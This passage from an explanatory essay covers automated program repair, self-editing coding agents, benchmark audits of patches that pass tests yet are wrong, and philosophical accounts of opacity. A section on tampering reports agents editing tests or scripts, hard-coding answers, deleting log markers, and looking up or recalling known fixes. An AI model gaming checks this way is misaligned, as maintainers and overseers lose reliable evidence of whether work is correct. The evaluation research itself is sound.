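Many successors have appeared. The highest SWE-bench score that *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists is 78.3%, which Liu and colleagues reported in 2026 for a subset of 60 tasks. They used a newer model, Qwen3.6, so the gap between 50% and 78.3% is weak evidence that their way of editing agents is better. The diagnosis step typically bases each change on one agent's attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) addresses this weakness by comparing agents across tasks and lines of descent before proposing a change.

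*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the successor that can edit the most of itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the diagnosis step and the system couldn't change it. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that proposes changes, and both belong to the same editable program. The second part is initially instructed only to modify any part of the code.

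For coding, this gave little advantage over the older system. The score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a comparable gain. It helped more in other work, such as predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper. The hyperagents reached 71% on papers kept out of the run, compared with 63% for an existing reviewing tool built by people. The first agent scored zero, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

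The researchers also tested whether the system had become better at improving agents. They took hyperagents developed on paper reviews and robot control, and gave them a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The table shows the gain in accuracy after 50 rounds, with the part that proposes changes held fixed:

| Parts carried over from earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
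|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 |
| Only the part that does the task | 10 points |
| Only the part that proposes changes | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

So the earlier runs had produced a better way of making changes, and it worked on an unfamiliar task. But improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Over 200 rounds in which both parts could change, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61% and those with a head start reached 64%, a difference that could be chance.

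### What stays fixed, and who knows why it works

Even a hyperagent can't edit the language model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as changing the agents' code and the archive while taking the model, the code repositories and the test feedback as given.

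The rule for choosing parents shows how much people still decide. In *Hyperagents*, each agent gets the weight

1 / (1 + exp(−10(*a* − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *a* is its score, *m* is the average score of the top three agents, and *n* is the number of its offspring that run. Suppose *m* is 0.45. An agent that scores 0.50 and has four offspring gets a weight of about 0.12, and one that scores 0.30 and has none gets about 0.18. The weaker agent is about one and a half times as likely to be the next parent, because someone decided that unexplored agents deserve a chance. In a side experiment, hyperagents could rewrite this rule. They did somewhat better than random choice and somewhat worse than the handwritten formula, though neither difference was statistically significant.

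Zhang and colleagues kept the scoring fixed partly to prevent agents from gaming it. People therefore still decide what counts as better. They can state that part of the explanation exactly: the current version exists because it, or its ancestors, scored well on these tasks under this rule.

Explaining why it scored well is harder. The archive contains every ancestor and every change, and individual changes are often easy to understand. For example, replacing only one piece of text might help an agent avoid overwriting the rest of a file by accident. Some hyperagents also kept notes on their own progress. In one entry, a model attributed a drop in accuracy to the previous generation's changes, which it said had "over-corrected" an earlier tendency to reject too many papers. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the model based it on a comparison of scores, and no experiment had tested it.

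The experiment with the mathematics problems did test an explanation, by moving one part of the program without the other. It showed which part produced the benefit, but not which of the many edits within that part mattered. Finding out would require removing the edits one at a time, much as GenProg does when it minimises a patch. GenProg only has to rerun a test suite after each removal, whereas here each removal would mean running an agent on dozens of tasks, probably several times, because the same agent can score differently between runs. Even then, the answer could be wrong, because some edits may help only in combination with others.

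## When a fix passes its checks and is still wrong

Someone who can't tell why a tool made an edit can still run the tests. How strongly a pass indicates that the edit is correct depends partly on the tests and partly on how many wrong patches the tool tried.

Suppose a tool generates 10,000 candidate patches for a bug, 1% of them are correct, and all 100 correct patches pass the tests. If 2% of the 9,900 wrong patches also pass, that adds 198, for a total of 298 passing patches. Even though the tests reject 98% of the wrong patches, about 66% of the patches that pass are wrong.

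In general, if *p* is the share of candidates that are correct, *r* the share of correct ones that pass and *q* the share of wrong ones that pass, then

share of passing patches that are correct = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

The share of wrong patches that pass, *q*, depends on how the patches were generated as well as on the tests. A search that uses test results as feedback gets better at producing patches that pass, partly in ways that have nothing to do with the requirement. If *q* rises from 2% to 20% with the same tests, 1,980 wrong patches pass alongside the same 100 correct ones, so only about 5% of passing patches are correct. The table assumes that every correct patch passes.

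| Correct candidates | Wrong candidates that pass | Passing patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 34% |
| 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% | 98% |
| 50% | 20% | 83% |

The first two rows may overstate how well the older search tools perform. Long and Rinard later analysed the patches that SPR and their own tool Prophet could generate and, as Wu and colleagues report, found that wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. At 100 to 1, a random choice among the passing patches would be right about 1% of the time, so these tools depend heavily on the order in which they try candidates. Long and Rinard also found that a larger search space could lead to fewer correct repairs, even though enlarging it can't remove correct patches. A tool that stops at an early passing patch is then more likely to find a wrong one first.

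### Audits of the early tools

GenProg's figure of 55 repaired bugs out of 105 was a count of plausible patches. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the archived patches and judged that GenProg had correctly repaired two of the 55. Many of the other patches failed the tests but had been counted as passing because of mistakes in the scripts that ran the tests. Wu and colleagues mention scripts that checked only a weak proxy for the program's output. The tests for the programming language PHP also used the patched interpreter to help check the results, so a patch could affect the verdict as well as the program.

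Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg. Most of GenProg's reported patches also amounted to deleting functionality, so its more elaborate search added very little on these bugs.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case in which GenProg was used to repair a sorting program that sometimes put numbers in the wrong order. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to return an empty list, which passed because nothing in an empty list is out of order. Nobody had written a test that the output must contain the numbers from the input, probably because this seemed too obvious to mention.

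In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) repaired small programs using one set of tests and scored the results with another. Wu and colleagues reported that stronger tests during repair were associated with better results on the separate tests. Reducing each patch to its smallest form did not eliminate overfitting, which makes sense because a patch that returns an empty list is already very small.

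### Patches by coding agents

Agents produce far more correct patches than the early tools did, so a patch that passes its tests should be more likely to be correct. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues that people had screened for quality.

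The researchers began by running every test in each project. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix, so a patch can break another part of the project without anyone noticing. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed the full set of tests.

Next they used a tool they call PatchDiff to look for differences that no existing test would reveal. It traces which functions depend on the changed code, then uses a language model to write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' patch, or the reverse. It runs each test 20 times with each patch and discards tests with unreliable results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches, or 29.6%. The projects' own tests had missed more than four in five of these.

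One of the 260 was for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) in SymPy failed with an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The function that extracts the imaginary part of a number returned an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true. The developers changed the condition to test whether the imaginary part was definitely nonzero. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Both patches allow the point (1, 2), but the agent's also allows points with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy should reject.

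A difference from the developers' patch need not be a mistake, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: resolved the issue but broke something else | 11 |
| Wrong: resolved the issue only for some inputs | 6 |
| Wrong: made an unneeded change or a plain error | 5 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Could not decide | 51 |

Even with the issue, the tests and the developers' fix, they couldn't decide on two thirds of the sample. The agents also tended to change too much. In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from a change that only the agent's patch made, and in four it came from a change that only the developers made.

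Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which raised the agents' reported success rates by a little over six percentage points. The estimate is cautious because it counts the undecided patches as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be at least 28%.

We can use the lower figure to estimate how strict the tests were. The three agents made 1,500 attempts, and 877 passed. About 96 of those were wrong. If the other 623 attempts were also wrong, the tests let through about 13% of the wrong patches, over six times the 2% in the opening example. A passing patch was still correct about 89% of the time, mainly because more than half of all the attempts were correct. If only 5% were correct, as might happen with harder bugs, and the tests were equally lenient, a passing patch would be correct about 29% of the time.

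Project maintainers ask for more than correct behaviour. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by agents, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and decided whether they would accept each one. They also reviewed 47 patches by people, which the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

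The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by that figure. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, became 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' passing patches.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not resolve the issue or broke other code, and others because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, so not all of the rejected half were wrong. The agents also had just one attempt, while a human developer can revise a patch after a review. The newest model in the experiment dates from 2025, and METR says that better prompting might fix many of the problems. Still, a benchmark score considerably overstates the share of issues these agents can resolve without human help.

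### Checks that could not have failed

Agents also run their own tests while they work, and a user may take these as further evidence that a fix is correct. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how much of this evidence concerns the bug. Whenever an agent ran a check after its first edit, they saved the state of the code. They then ran the same check on three versions: the original with the bug, the agent's saved version, and the version with the developers' fix.

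For the delivery function, a test that an 8-pound order costs 5 pounds to deliver passes on both the faulty code and the repaired code. It can reveal that a patch broke something, but not whether the patch fixed the bug. A test with a 15-pound order detects the bug, because it fails on the faulty code and passes with both the agent's patch and the developers' fix. In the formula, the 8-pound test gives *q* and *r* the same value for any wrong patch that leaves small orders alone, so a pass doesn't change the odds.

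In 643 runs on 110 tasks, Xu and Wu collected 2,548 passing checks that they could compare in this way, and 46.0% of them gave no information about the bug. In 23.8% of the runs where they did not intervene, the agent submitted a patch whose only passing checks were of this uninformative kind. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem isn't limited to older models.

The researchers also tried telling the agent when a check had also passed on the faulty code. This reduced the share of such submissions by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder to think about its evidence. They had decided beforehand that a reduction of less than 10 points might not matter in practice. The share of bugs the agent fixed did not detectably change. With a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the reminder helped, but the extra information had no measurable additional effect.

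### Security patches

Security patches are often tested on a single input that crashed the unpatched program. This is a weak test because an attacker can try other inputs. Several studies from 2026 compare it with stricter tests.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The agents received one crashing input for each flaw. The benchmark then checked their patches on more inputs, generated by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. Some of these inputs, typically a few dozen per flaw, triggered the same flaw. Others were harmless, and on those the patched program had to produce the same output as a version with a carefully checked fix. Each patch also had to pass the project's own tests.

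| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Stops all the crashes | Keeps other behaviour intact | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Averaged over all 11 agents, the success rate on the single crash test was 1.83 times the rate on the full set of checks. The crash test also hid most of the improvement between models. In OpenHands, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are two points apart on the original crash and 16 points apart on the full set.

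A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows how a patch can stop a crash without fixing its cause. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array, and the part of mruby that runs the compiled code relies on this. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, the arguments in certain 15-argument calls were not packed. The program then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it shouldn't have.

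The developers corrected the condition in the compiler, while the agent added a check where the program crashed to confirm that the value is an array. But several other routines read arguments the same way, and a similar call through one of them still reads the wrong memory. If the first argument happens to be an array, it passes the new check, and the program treats it as the whole list of arguments. The program then computes a wrong result without any error message, which is arguably harder to notice than the crash.

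Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so the success rates they report are probably lower than for ordinary flaws. They may also have rejected a few valid patches, because they compared outputs and a valid patch can handle an unusual input differently from the reference fix.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, judged patches for 112 security bugs by a different standard, the tests that maintainers had added with their own fixes. This is the Northwestern University experiment mentioned earlier. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only 60.7%. For Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older model, the figures were 77.7% and 43.8%. The gap was slightly smaller for Opus, but about a third of its crash-stopping patches still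 failed the maintainers' tests. The projects' existing tests caught few of these failures, since Opus's patches passed them 94.6% of the time.

One of the 112 bugs concerned PHP's range function, which lists the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the function wrongly concluded that both endpoints were text. The maintainers corrected how it determines their types. A more defensive patch would check the endpoints just before the function reads them as text, and report an error if either is not text. That patch also stops the crash and passes PHP's earlier tests, but it rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text '0' to a number.

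A patch that stops a crash but breaks part of a feature can still help if the maintainer knows it is a stopgap, because it can block a known attack while somebody works on the real fix. Le and colleagues call such a patch "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong, since the false assurance comes from recording the flaw as fixed.

A patch can also pass ordinary tests without stopping the attack. In Al-Maamari (2026), *Why LLMs Fail*, a Gemini Flash model wrote 319 patches for 64 flaws in Java programs, without seeing the attacks or running any tests. The project's ordinary tests all passed for 112 patches, but the attack still worked against 33 of those, or 29%. Patches can introduce new flaws as well. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, had Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, write patches for more than 20,000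 SWE-bench issues. Automatic scanners found 185 new vulnerabilities in the model's patches and 20 in the developers' patches. Both rates are below one vulnerability per hundred issues, though scanners miss many flaws.

Newer models also had a low success rate in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The password-manager company had ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six recently disclosed flaws in programs including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. It analysed 6,080 patches:

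| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were also fragile. One of the flaws, in the Spring AI library, let an attacker's text reach a component that executes expressions. Both models often wrote patches that neutralised certain characters in the text first. An attacker may find harmful text that doesn't use those characters, so the sound fix is to replace the component with a restricted one.

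These percentages are precise averages for the six flaws tested, since they come from six thousand patches, but they are weak evidence about other flaws. 1Password picked flaws whose complete fixes required changes in several places, and the results varied widely among them. It also deliberately put wrong information in some of the prompts. The share of clean patches was 31% when the prompt gave carefully checked information about the flaw and its fix, and 15% when it gave wrong information about the cause or the direction of the fix.

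1Password used default tool settings and a cost limit to imitate how developers might work. After publication, it added that, according to feedback, these constraints may have limited what the tools could produce. It now wants to find out what effect stronger verification has. The 26% comes from one way of using two models on six difficult flaws, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the success rate of AI patching. Good information raised the clean share only to 31%, which is still discouraging, though the same constraints applied there.

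### Tampering with the tests

Agents sometimes tamper with the tests, either by changing the test, the script that runs it or the data the script reads, or by writing the expected answers for the test inputs into the program. The self-improving agent in the previous section did the first of these when it deleted its log markers. Tampering is worse for the user than ordinary overfitting, which leaves the tests alone, because the test results stop depending on whether the program works. With *q* and *r* both at 100%, a passing patch in the opening example would be correct 1% of the time, the same as if there were no tests.

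A wrong fix can also pass its checks without any intent to cheat. Lehman and colleagues describe a search that scored evolving programs by comparing their output with files that contained the right answers. One program deleted those files when it ran, and the scoring script then gave it and others a perfect score. Random changes had produced that program, and selection kept it because of its score.

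Experimenters can prevent much of this by keeping the tests out of reach. A model that can't see the SWE-bench tests can't write their answers into its patch unless it has already learned them. Le and colleagues also restore the relevant test files after the agent finishes, which undoes any edits it made. In everyday work, an agent can usually edit the tests, and often should, because when a user asks for a change in behaviour, the old tests need to change too. An edit to a test file is therefore only a reason to look more closely.

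A general rate for tampering by current agents is hard to give because it depends on whether the agent can see and change the tests, and probably on how hard it is to solve the problem properly. A figure from one experiment therefore doesn't carry over to another. There are recent counts for a related shortcut, looking up the answer. 1Password set aside 400 of its 6,480 original attempts, about 6%, because the model appeared to have searched for the existing fix.

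A model may also remember a fix from its training. Shen and colleagues compared agents' patches for 300 older flaws with the developers' patches and found about 25% extremely similar, versus 11% when the same models worked without an agent's tools. The researchers treat these patches as memorised, but some may simply be the obvious fix, such as a missing bounds check that any competent programmer would put in the same place. An agent that can explore the project is more likely to find that place. To reduce the effect of memory, PatchBench moves old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrites the code around them.

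### Correct patches that fail

Stricter tests let fewer wrong patches through, but they can also reject correct ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from that benchmark. OpenAI selected tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them, mostly of two kinds:

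- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one issue asked a tool that draws diagrams of programs to take account of Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the developers had happened to create and the issue never mentioned. A patch without a function of that name failed, however well it worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered things that the issue hadn't asked for. In one task from SymPy, the developers had fixed three problems at once. The description mentioned one, and the tests checked all three.

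The 59.4% rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which a model often failed, but it still means that about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%) were faulty. An agent that had only the issue and the code should have failed most of these, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the project. A pass on such a task is mainly evidence that the answer was in the model's training data.

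OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but that benchmark seems to have similar problems. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI has since found serious defects in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

Correct patches can also fail because of the software that runs the tests. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) measures this using patches in which a language model reproduced the developers' fix exactly. Such a copy must pass, so any recorded failure is an error in the testing. In an archive of patches for Java bugs, 33.5% of GPT-4's exact copies had recorded failures, compared with 2.5% of the copies by another model, RepairLLaMA, for the same bugs. Comparing the two models by these records would therefore understate GPT-4's performance.

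Le and colleagues describe an agent that correctly fixed a flaw in Fiber, a web framework for Go, and then followed good practice by improving an existing test to cover the flaw. The maintainers had rewritten the same test, and their version conflicted with the agent's when the evaluation script tried to apply it on top. The script therefore recorded the correct patch as a failure. Restoring the test files before applying the maintainers' version prevents such conflicts as well as tampering.

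The formula shows when it is worth using stricter tests that also reject some correct patches. Suppose that in the opening example the new tests reject 40% of the correct patches but let through only 0.5% of the wrong ones. Then 60 correct patches and about 50 wrong ones pass, so a passing patch is correct about 55% of the time, up from 34%. Losing those correct patches is worthwhile if the tool can easily generate more. If the new tests reject 40% of the correct patches and still let through 2% of the wrong ones, the share falls to about 23%, because the tests reject more correct patches without catching any more wrong ones.

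More tests also can't settle every doubt, since passing them doesn't prove a patch correct. According to Nafis, a human review can establish that a patch is correct, as can a proof that it is equivalent to the developers' fix. In his study, 34.7 hours of additional testing failed to settle which of two methods chose better patches. Running the developers' fix again settled the question in 0.8 hours and showed that some of the recorded failures were mistakes.

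Patches written by people have the same problems. According to Wu and colleagues, Smith and colleagues found that novice programmers' patches also overfit. Shen and colleagues had to drop some tasks after finding that the developers' security fixes they wanted to use as references did not remove the cause of the flaw. METR's maintainers, who did not know where the patches came from, rejected 32% of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. Many of those rejections were probably about details, because the maintainers rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

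## What it means for a program's making to be opaque

When tests don't show whether a patch is correct, a maintainer may want to know how the tool produced it. Often nobody can explain this, not even the people who built the tool. Philosophers of science call this problem opacity. They developed the idea mainly for computer simulations, whose results scientists use even though nobody can follow all the computations.

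*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the usual starting definition. A process is epistemically opaque (opaque with respect to knowledge) to a person at a particular time if the person does not know, at that time, every epistemically relevant element of it. Which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process and sometimes on the person. One mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention.

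Suppose a programmer has changed `x > 10` to `x > 20` in the shop's delivery function. A maintainer approving the change needs to know where the 20 came from, but not which part of the computer's memory held it. If the programmer explains that the number comes from the shop's complaint, the process is no longer opaque to the maintainer, even though the process itself is the same.

Humphreys also defines a stronger kind of opacity. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. A missing log causes only ordinary opacity, because somebody can switch logging on. The calculations behind a language model's output are a better candidate for the stronger kind. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 32 years to do a billion, and a model does billions for each token.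 But this makes the process essentially opaque only if the individual multiplications are relevant. If someone found a correct one-page summary of what the multiplications achieve, a person who read it might know everything relevant.

Humphreys stresses how fast and complex such computations are. Creel (2020) replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed is not the problem. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but people can read the code and the logs afterwards. A large enough program takes too long to check, however slowly it ran. But the reader's time does matter. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser 2026) applies the idea to language models and describes a process as opaque when its steps can't be surveyed in time for the person who has to decide. An engineer might need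 a week to understand a log but have only ten minutes during an outage.

### Secrecy, skill and method

Opacity can have several sources, and they call for different remedies. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, names three, in a discussion of systems such as spam filters and credit scoring:

- **Secrecy.** A company or a government keeps the details to itself. Disclosure would help.
- **Lack of skill.** Most people can't read code. They could learn, or ask someone who can.
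- **The method itself.** Machine learning adjusts a huge number of values at once to improve a score, and people don't reason in that way. Neither disclosure nor training removes this mismatch.

*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity, and treats only her third source as a variant of what Humphreys meant. Humphreys's definition, as worded, is broader, since a person also lacks relevant knowledge when a company refuses to show them its code. But the builders of a repair tool have its code and can read it. If they still can't explain its steps, the cause must be the method or the amount of computation.

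### Algorithm, code and run

Creel also sets secrecy and lack of skill aside, and asks what skilled builders can know about a system. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the data.

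A person can understand a program's algorithm, its code, or a particular run without understanding the others. Cosmologists once computed the same function with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. They knew what both were supposed to compute, but they had to compare the results to discover coding errors that their field had overlooked. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics. Someone who knew the algorithm and the code perfectly would still have to examine the particular run to find such an error.

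The table applies Creel's distinctions to four kinds of tool, assuming the best access that their builders could have.

| Tool | Algorithm | Code | Particular run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising compiler | Known: people wrote each transformation and can say why it is safe | Large, with transformations that affect one another | Builders can print the program after each transformation |
| Evolutionary repair tool | Known: a loop of random edits and tests | Short enough to read | A log can hold every draw and score, but no further reason for a draw |
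| Constraint solver | Known: rules of logic, plus rules of thumb for what to try next | Large and heavily tuned | Each deduction has a reason, but there may be millions of them |
| Language model | The training procedure is known, but mostly not the procedure the model learned | The code that runs the network is fairly short, and the weights are unlabelled numbers | Anyone with the weights can record every calculation, but not what most of them mean |

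The compiler is opaque mainly because of its size. It might replace a multiplication by 8 with a faster operation that shifts the binary digits three places, and its builders can explain why that is safe. Predicting what dozens of such transformations will do together is much harder. Compiler builders have long struggled to choose the order in which to apply them, because each one changes the code the next one works on.

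A constraint solver may take more steps than anyone could follow, but its answer has an exact meaning. If a solver without bugs reports that no input makes two pieces of code behave differently, they are equivalent. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) proposes that compilers consult a solver during optimisation, because conventional methods miss improvements that take deeper reasoning to prove safe. For those improvements, a builder's reason for a change would be that the solver found no counterexample, rather than a rule that a person wrote.

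Developers can inspect nearly everything about the evolutionary tool except a reason for each edit, whereas the unknown part of the language model is the algorithm it learned. Creel notes that a machine-learning system has at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. Builders who say they know how a language model works are right if they mean the first, but they know little about the second.

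### The argument that builders cannot explain the steps

The table suggests why people say that the builders of such tools can't explain what happens between the request and the result. The argument goes as follows:

1. To explain a step is to give a reason for it that a person can follow.
2. An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, and nothing in it represents a reason. A trained model does depend on its weights, but no designer gave them a meaning.
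3. A log can record only what was in the process.
4. Therefore even a complete log contains no explanation, and builders who have nothing better can't give one.

Creel similarly writes that a complex system contains the information needed to produce an output, but not always in the form of reasons that people can understand. The argument doesn't apply to compilers or solvers, because each of their steps comes with a reason, even if nobody has time to read them all.

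**Causes can explain too.** A cat knocking over a vase explains why the vase is broken, even if the cat had no reason to do it. Creel points out that, on some leading accounts of science, explaining something means identifying the parts of a mechanism and how they cause the result. By that standard, a log of GenProg's work on the divisor function explains the patch completely. A random draw inserted `exit(0)`, the program stopped after printing its answer, every test passed, and the search ended.

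This history is also useful, because a maintainer can learn from it that a random edit became a finished patch after passing only a couple of tests. But it gives them no reason to expect the patch to be correct on other inputs. So the claim that explanations must give reasons holds only for explanations meant to justify a step. Maintainers want these explanations when the tests leave a patch in doubt, and the argument is best read as being about them.

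**Reasons do influence a search.** Somebody wrote the test gcd(0, 55) because the program should print 55 and stop. The search kept the successful variant because it did so, much as hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. In this sense, the test's purpose is part of the explanation of the patch.

A patch's purpose seems to explain the patch, but it accounts only for what the test checks. It explains why the final patch stops the endless loop, but not why GenProg used `exit(0)` instead of another edit that would also have passed. When a patch overfits, the mistake is in the part that the tests did not constrain.

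Something can have a function even if nobody designed it. Nobody designed the valves of the heart, but physiologists found out what they do. The weights of a language model might also have functions that people can discover, and researchers have already interpreted some fragments. The lack of a designer who gave the weights a meaning therefore shows only that the builders don't know that meaning from having built the model. Training also set the weights of the repair tool Prophet, but each of those weights belongs to a feature that Prophet's designers chose and described, so they can say what a high value means.

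**A log of a program's steps may be only the start of an explanation.** According to Creel, Humphreys suggested in earlier work that a computation would become transparent if somebody slowed it down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel objects that, for a large program, this could take longer than a human lifetime, and that a person who finished might still not understand how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result. In a neural network, for example, someone could trace every unit's response to an image and predict how the network will classify it without knowing why it classifies images correctly.

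Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a related difficulty. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature. However, someone who already had the concept of temperature could calculate it from the molecules' speeds, which are on the tape.

Builders can rerun a program with a single change and compare the results, as GenProg does when it minimises a patch. So even if a complete log contains no explanation, builders may be able to produce one if they have the right concepts and the resources to run the experiments.

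The objections still allow the narrower claim that building a tool and keeping complete logs does not by itself give anyone the reasons for its steps. They also show that the argument treats two different situations as one. There may be an undiscovered reason why a language model produced one edit rather than another, whereas once GenProg's log is complete, there is nothing more to discover about why a draw picked `exit(0)`.

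Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" both for a property of a system and for the situation of the people dealing with it. Humphreys's definition is of the second kind. It implies that GenProg's search is transparent to anyone who has read the full log, because that reader knows every relevant element. Alvarado (2021) objects in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that accounts like this trace opacity to a person's limitations, when some of it has other sources. The lack of a reason for a step is plausibly one such source. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, also considers Humphreys's definition too narrow.

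It therefore seems sensible to call the making of a patch opaque whether the reasons behind it are unknown or absent. Either way, how the patch was made doesn't help the maintainer judge it, beyond the checks it passed. But the patch itself may still be easy to understand, so the opacity of the product has to be judged separately. A product is opaque to a person who can read it but can't see how it produces its results.

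### A circuit that depended on unconnected parts

The clearest case of opacity in both respects is a piece of hardware. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1997) used an evolutionary search to configure a chip made of small cells. A string of bits determines what each cell computes and how it connects to its neighbours. Thompson used a block of 100 cells, which takes 1,800 bits to configure.

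The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 for the other. Many people thought the task was impossible. The circuit had no clock, and each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the cycles it had to measure.

The search began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and based its score on how much the average output voltage differed between them. It then bred new strings from the better ones, much as GenProg does with programs. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

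Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit used. Only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. He held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32. Some of these 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic effects.

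The chip's designers meant the cells to act as logic gates, with outputs of 0 or 1. But the cells are made of transistors, which can also take values in between, and the search kept any arrangement that scored well on this particular chip. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range of the experiment, but made errors when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the windows. When he loaded the same string onto another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%.

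A complete log of the search would hold around 250,000 strings with their scores. It would contain nothing about electromagnetic effects or temperature, because the experiment never measured them for each string. In Creel's terms, Thompson knew the search algorithm and every bit of the result, but lacked knowledge of the run. The log would leave out some of the causes, which is a simpler reason than the argument gave to think that a log isn't an explanation.

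Later analysis explained much of the circuit's behavior, but not the core of its timing mechanism. The unconnected cells seem to adjust small delays in signals that pass next to them. Even without a full explanation, the analysts could show that the circuit is unlikely to start misbehaving after long use, because it returns to the same stable logic state in every cycle of the input.

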